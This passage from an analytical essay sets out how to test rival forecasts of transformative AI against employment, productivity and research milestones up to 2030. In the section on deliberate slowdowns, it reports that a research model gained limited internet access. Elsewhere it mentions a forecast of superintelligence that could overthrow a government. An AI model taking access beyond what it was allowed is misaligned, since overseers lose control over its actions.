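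Given those limits, a reasonable threshold is a fall of at least 10% in US cognitive employment between mid-2026 and the end of 2029, with GDP growing by more than 4% a year for two years. Losing about 10 million office jobs during a boom should greatly surprise Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to remain necessary for the work between the tasks that AI can do. A fall of less than 2% should surprise the AI Futures Project only if AI better than top experts had been commercially available for a year or two. A fall of 4% would fit either forecast.

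Figures from before 2028 will do little to separate the forecasts, since almost all the difference between Korinek and colleagues' scenarios appears after 2027. Young workers' employment could provide earlier evidence. If AI caused the fall in employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among these workers, the fall should spread to people in their thirties and forties in the same occupations as AI takes on work that requires more experience. If the fall came from the end of a hiring boom in 2022, young people's employment in those occupations should recover once firms start hiring again.

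## What falls due between 2027 and 2030

Employment figures will do little to distinguish the forecasts before 2028, but the boldest predictions about AI research fall due at the end of 2027. The table lists the main tests in date order. A result is rated strong if it is at least five times as probable under one forecast as under the other. These ratings are judgements, because the camps have given few probabilities. Neither camp has agreed to the thresholds for forecasting contests, adoption, productivity, employment and drugs.

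| Due | Observation | What settles it | Transformative-AI forecast | Normal-technology forecast | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | A superhuman AI researcher exists | METR's estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic; new rounds of the Epoch and CRUX research tests | Likely | No | Strong only if yes |
| End of 2027 | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | No agreed source; experts in many fields would have to compare AI's work with their own | 35% to 65% | No | Strong only if yes |
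| March 2028 | OpenAI has an automated AI researcher | OpenAI's announcement | Yes | Perhaps, with people still choosing the problems | Weak |
| July 2028 | Bots have beaten professional forecasters by 5 points in two seasons | Metaculus | Likely | No | Strong only if yes |
| Third quarter of 2028 | Sunday's share of firms' AI use | Ramp's payment data | At least 8% | At most 12% | Strong only above 12% |
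| End of 2028 | AI saturates the capability benchmarks in the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 reports | Published scores | Quite possible | Quite possible | Weak |
| Early 2029 | People still do most jobs, and strong AGI does not exist | Employment statistics; no agreed source for strong AGI | No longer expected | Yes | Strong only if no |
| End of 2029 | AI books flights as reliably as a travel agent | Nobody yet; a consumer group could run the trial | Perhaps | No | Strong only if yes |
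| End of 2029 | US cognitive employment has fallen by 10% since mid-2026, with GDP growth above 4% for two years | Household survey and GDP accounts | Possible | No | Strong only if yes |
| Start of 2030 | AI matches the best experts in every field | No agreed source | Likely | No | Strong both ways |
| Early 2030 | US labour productivity grew by more than 4% a year from 2027 to 2029 | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Yes, if superhuman AI is in wide use by 2028 | No | Strong only if yes |
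| End of 2030 | People use generative AI in 24% of US working hours | Real-Time Population Survey | Yes | About 8% to 10% | Strong only if yes |
| End of 2030 | US regulators have approved ten new non-cancer drugs that entered human trials in 2027 or later | Food and Drug Administration | Possible | No | Strong only if yes |

Most of these tests can give strong evidence in only one direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the transformative-AI forecast gives a 70% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 and the normal-technology forecast gives 3%. If one arrives, the result favours the transformative-AI forecast by a likelihood ratio of about 23 to 1. If none does, the result favours the normal-technology forecast by only about 3 to 1, because the transformative-AI forecast gave that outcome a 30% chance.

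One exception is the prediction that AI will match the best experts in every field by the start of 2030. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts before 2028, so they might reasonably give an 80% chance that it will match them by the start of 2030. If the normal-technology probability is 2%, a correct prediction would favour the transformative-AI forecast by 40 to 1, and a wrong one would favour the normal-technology forecast by about 5 to 1.

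The joint statement's two tests for 2029 have become more useful since Asterisk published it, because Kokotajlo now expects superintelligence in 2027. If AI still has trouble navigating an airline's website in 2029, that will be strong evidence against his forecast.

OpenAI's target is a weak test because the company itself will decide what counts as an automated researcher. If there is no superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, there will almost certainly be no AI that beats top experts at everything either, so those two failed predictions should count as one.

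### Forecasters outside the two camps

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

Patel's main reason is the speed of progress in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, but an AI company only needs a training method that works, and can measure whether one does. Skill at well-defined problems should therefore be more useful in AI research than in mathematics. He also cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

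Patel still thinks present AI is worse than people at almost everything. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. OpenAI released those models about six years apart, so AI would have to improve at roughly six times its average pace over that period. Patel should be surprised if the pace at leading companies is still less than three times that average at the end of 2028. He should also be surprised if AI equals the best AI researchers but still can't learn his editor's job a year or two later.

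Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. He doubts that AI can keep making itself much better with a fixed supply of chips and data. In the November debate with Kokotajlo, he gave a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Patel reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil gives an explosion before 2029 one chance in five, so it should surprise him only mildly. If Kokotajlo's figure is 55%, an explosion would favour his view over Erdil's by less than 3 to 1, and the lack of one would favour Erdil's by less than 2 to 1. Erdil should be more surprised if the pace of progress rose above 4 at a company whose computing power for research had stopped growing, because that is the loop he doubts. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, but allows that it might take until 2028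 or 2029. He should be very surprised if it has not happened by 2030.

Erdil also predicted that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and will control robots that do simple tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. Because he expects both, success at either would not count against his date of 2040. Patel suggests measuring how quickly AI masters an unfamiliar game, since people learn new games much faster than AI does. A trial that recorded both wins and hours of practice would check Erdil's prediction about games and measure the learning ability that Patel thinks present AI lacks.

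Other forecasts are much further apart. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median date for AGI was 2050, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026). The panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms experts in the top 10% at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the cost of a person. Its members answered in April and May 2026, before METR's report and most of the mathematical results, so it would be worth asking them again.

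### The order in which signals should arrive

If Kokotajlo's team is right, the evidence should arrive in roughly this order:

1. During 2027, the pace of AI progress rises well above 2, and AI passes tests of inventing new methods.
2. Within months, AI also becomes good at work that is hard to grade, such as running a project.
3. During 2028, AI companies' revenue climbs steeply, and firms let agents do much more work without approval.
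4. By 2029, productivity jumps and office employment falls in the industries that use AI most.
5. In early 2030, national statistics confirm the change.

Real interest rates could rise at any point in this sequence.

The camps disagree most about the step from AI research to other work. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's findings are evidence only about automating AI research, not about this later step, where many people with longer timelines expect a shortage of data to hold AI back. Similarly, Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects AI to become superhuman within a few years at engineering the large computer systems that train models, but doesn't expect this to make the models very different in kind.

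Lifland and colleagues think AI may well complete this step within 2027. If AI were still poor at hard-to-grade work a year after a superhuman AI researcher arrived, that would be the earliest good evidence that the chain had stalled, coming at least a year before the productivity figures.

Signals that arrive out of order probably have a cause other than AI. Mutikani (2026) suggests in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that the surge in US productivity in the third quarter of 2026 could explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month while GDP grew quickly. AI is unlikely to have caused most of that surge, because people were still using it so little.

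### When the figures for 2028 become firm

The official US figures for 2028 will start to appear in January 2029, but the agencies will keep revising them for years. The table assumes that the agencies keep to their present timetables.

| Series | First figures for the whole of 2028 | Main revisions | Reasonably firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll employment | January 2029 | February 2029 and February 2030 | February 2030 |
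| GDP | Late January 2029 | Every September from 2029 | September 2031 |
| Labour productivity | Early February 2029 | March, May and November 2029, then yearly | November 2031 |
| Total factor productivity by industry | December 2029 | March 2030, then yearly | December 2031 |

GDP takes so long to settle because tax returns arrive late. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) revises about five years of data every September. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) explains that the latest update used business tax returns for 2023 because those for 2024 were not ready. With the same delay, returns for 2028 will enter the accounts in September 2031.

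The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) needs GDP data to calculate productivity. It publishes a preliminary estimate within 40 days of the end of the period, revises it about 30 days later and again about 60 days after that, and updates it each November for the annual GDP changes, according to BLS's *Office of Productivity and Technology*. Total factor productivity figures take longer. BLS first published its industry figures for 2024 on 19 December 2025 and revised them three months later, according to *Revised Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2026).

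Every year BLS also corrects its payroll survey against a nearly complete count of jobs in March. The survey overcounted jobs by 79,000 in the year to March 2026, and the final correction is due in February 2027, according to American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare*. On the same schedule, the figures for April to December 2028 will not be corrected until February 2030. The test of cognitive employment depends less on this correction, because the household survey records occupations and the payroll survey does not.

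These revisions affect a single quarter's growth rate much more than an average over several years. BLS expects the second revision to change a preliminary quarterly growth rate by between −1.0 and +1.3 percentage points about 80% of the time. When BLS raised third-quarter 2026 growth by 1.3 points, full-year growth rose only from 2.1%, the figure in its *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, to 2.4%. The same change would move a three-year average by about 0.1 points.

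Large payroll corrections have a bigger effect. The average correction over ten years was 0.2% of employment, but the preliminary one for March 2025 removed 911,000 jobs, or 0.6%, according to RSM's *The upcoming benchmark revisions to jobs data*. If a correction of that size lowered hours by the same percentage and left output unchanged, it would add 0.6 points to one year's productivity growth and 0.2 points to a three-year average. A reader can therefore judge the 4% productivity test in March 2030 unless the average is within about half a point of the threshold. If it is, the judgment should wait until November 2032, when the productivity figures will include tax data for 2029.

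The definition of GDP may also change before the tests fall due. BEA comprehensively revises its GDP statistics about every five years, most recently in 2023, and these revisions can change what counts as output. The IMF's *Session 3 SNA and BPM Implementation Plan* (2026) sets a target of 2029 to 2030 for countries to adopt new international accounting standards. If GDP growth jumps in those years, forecasters will need to check how much of the jump remains under the old definition. BEA (2025) now lists investment in data-centre buildings separately, which will make AI's effects easier to follow.

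Publication dates can also slip. BEA cancelled its first estimate of GDP for the third quarter of 2025 after a government shutdown (*Economic Release Schedule Updates*, 2025) and did not publish an initial estimate until 23 December. Forecasters should therefore specify which estimate will settle a test, such as the first revised one, as well as its expected date.

### Reading mixed results

The tests will probably not all favour the same side. It helps to separate how fast new inventions appear, including better AI, from how fast people and firms put them to use.

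| | Slow diffusion | Fast diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast invention** | AI improves quickly and solves many open problems, but most people use it for little of their work and growth stays ordinary. | AI takes over most of the work in many firms, and growth exceeds anything on record. |
| **Slow invention** | AI levels off, firms use it for a few tasks, and many data centres lose money. | Firms learn to use AI much like today's, and productivity rises as it did with computers. |

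The transformative-AI forecast fits the cell with fast invention and fast diffusion. The normal-technology forecast fits either cell with slow diffusion, because Narayanan and Kapoor never predicted that AI would stop improving.

As of late 2026, the evidence best fits fast invention and slow diffusion. Mathematics has sped up enormously, and AI research probably has too, but medicine shows no comparable change. People still use AI for only a small share of their working hours, though the heaviest spenders among Ramp's customers are already closer to fast diffusion.

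The world could be in this cell for a time under either forecast, so the direction of change matters more than the current position. Generative AI's share of working hours offers an early check. It was 3.4% at the end of 2025, and economists expect it to be 24% in 2030 if AI progress is rapid and 8% if progress is slow. If the share follows an S-curve, it should be about 12% at the end of 2028 on the rapid path and about 6% on the slow one. A share above 9% at that point would suggest that diffusion is speeding up.

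If the pace of AI research has reached 4 by then but the share of working hours is still 6%, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that obstacles outside the laboratory set the speed, as long as companies had released their best models. If companies had kept those models for their own research, it would be too early to tell whether the claim is right.

If instead AI research had slowed but people were using AI in 12% of their working hours, Kokotajlo's team would have been wrong about self-improvement, and Narayanan and Kapoor would have underestimated how quickly offices could adopt AI.

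### Deliberate slowdowns

Several forecasts apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI down. The AI Futures Project made its August 2026 forecasts "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible", and its November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In July the same group proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If governments followed this proposal, nobody could check the group's forecasts.

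Some slowing has already happened. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development but has not become law, according to Reason (2026).

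OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days at one company, so it can't excuse a forecast that misses by six months. A law that stopped frontier training across the United States for a year would be a valid reason to set aside a 2027 or 2028 deadline.

A forecast with such a condition also sounds more confident than it is. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. A fair comparison of forecasts uses either all conditional probabilities or all overall ones.

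A slowdown would also be evidence for the transformative-AI forecast, because people are more likely to slow AI down if it becomes frightening. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a major slowdown has a 50% probability under the transformative-AI forecast and 10% under the normal-technology forecast. A slowdown would then favour the transformative-AI forecast by 5 to 1, even though it would leave the later tests unresolved. The true ratio is probably lower, since governments can also slow AI down out of fear of something that never happens.

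Regulation creates a different problem for the normal-technology forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor expect rules about safety and liability to slow the use of AI, so a law that requires doctors to approve AI's diagnoses is part of what they predict. They do not predict a ban on training new models, so they should not count slow growth caused by such a ban as a success.

### Agreeing on excuses in advance

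Forecasters can make these exceptions fair by writing them down before the result is known. For the superhuman AI researcher, the terms might be:

- The deadline is 31 December 2027. METR's estimate and new rounds of the Epoch and CRUX tests decide the result, and AI has to meet the agreed threshold on all of them.
- If Anthropic refuses METR access, the other tests decide.
- The forecast is void if companies with more than half of the world's frontier computing power stop training for at least 90 days in total.
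- A shorter pause extends the deadline by its length multiplied by the share of frontier computing power it affects. If OpenAI had a third of that power, its 11-day pause would have added about four days.
- If the forecasters say that a company is hiding such a system, an outside group has to confirm it by the end of 2028. Otherwise the forecast has failed.

If AI must pass every test, forecasters can't claim success based on the easiest one alone. Lee describes a similar rule in the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. Under that rule, two of the report's ten predictions from 2025 were hits, five were partial hits and three were misses. But one of its new predictions is "AGI 2027", with no definition, so nobody can grade it fairly.

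Narayanan and Kapoor need terms of this kind too, because Narayanan makes an exception for a future discontinuity. Unless they define it, almost any surprise could qualify as a discontinuity and so not count against their framework. They could say, for example, that a pace above 4 for a full year, mostly because of AI, would be a discontinuity, and that one before 2030 would mean their forecast had failed. In the joint statement, they accepted a similar rule for strong AGI within a decade.

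Forecasters should also give a probability for each event that would excuse a missed prediction. If a forecaster puts the chance of a major slowdown at 10% a year and then blames one three years in a row, the combined probability is one in a thousand, assuming the years are independent. Even if all three slowdowns were real, the forecaster badly underestimated how likely people were to slow AI down.
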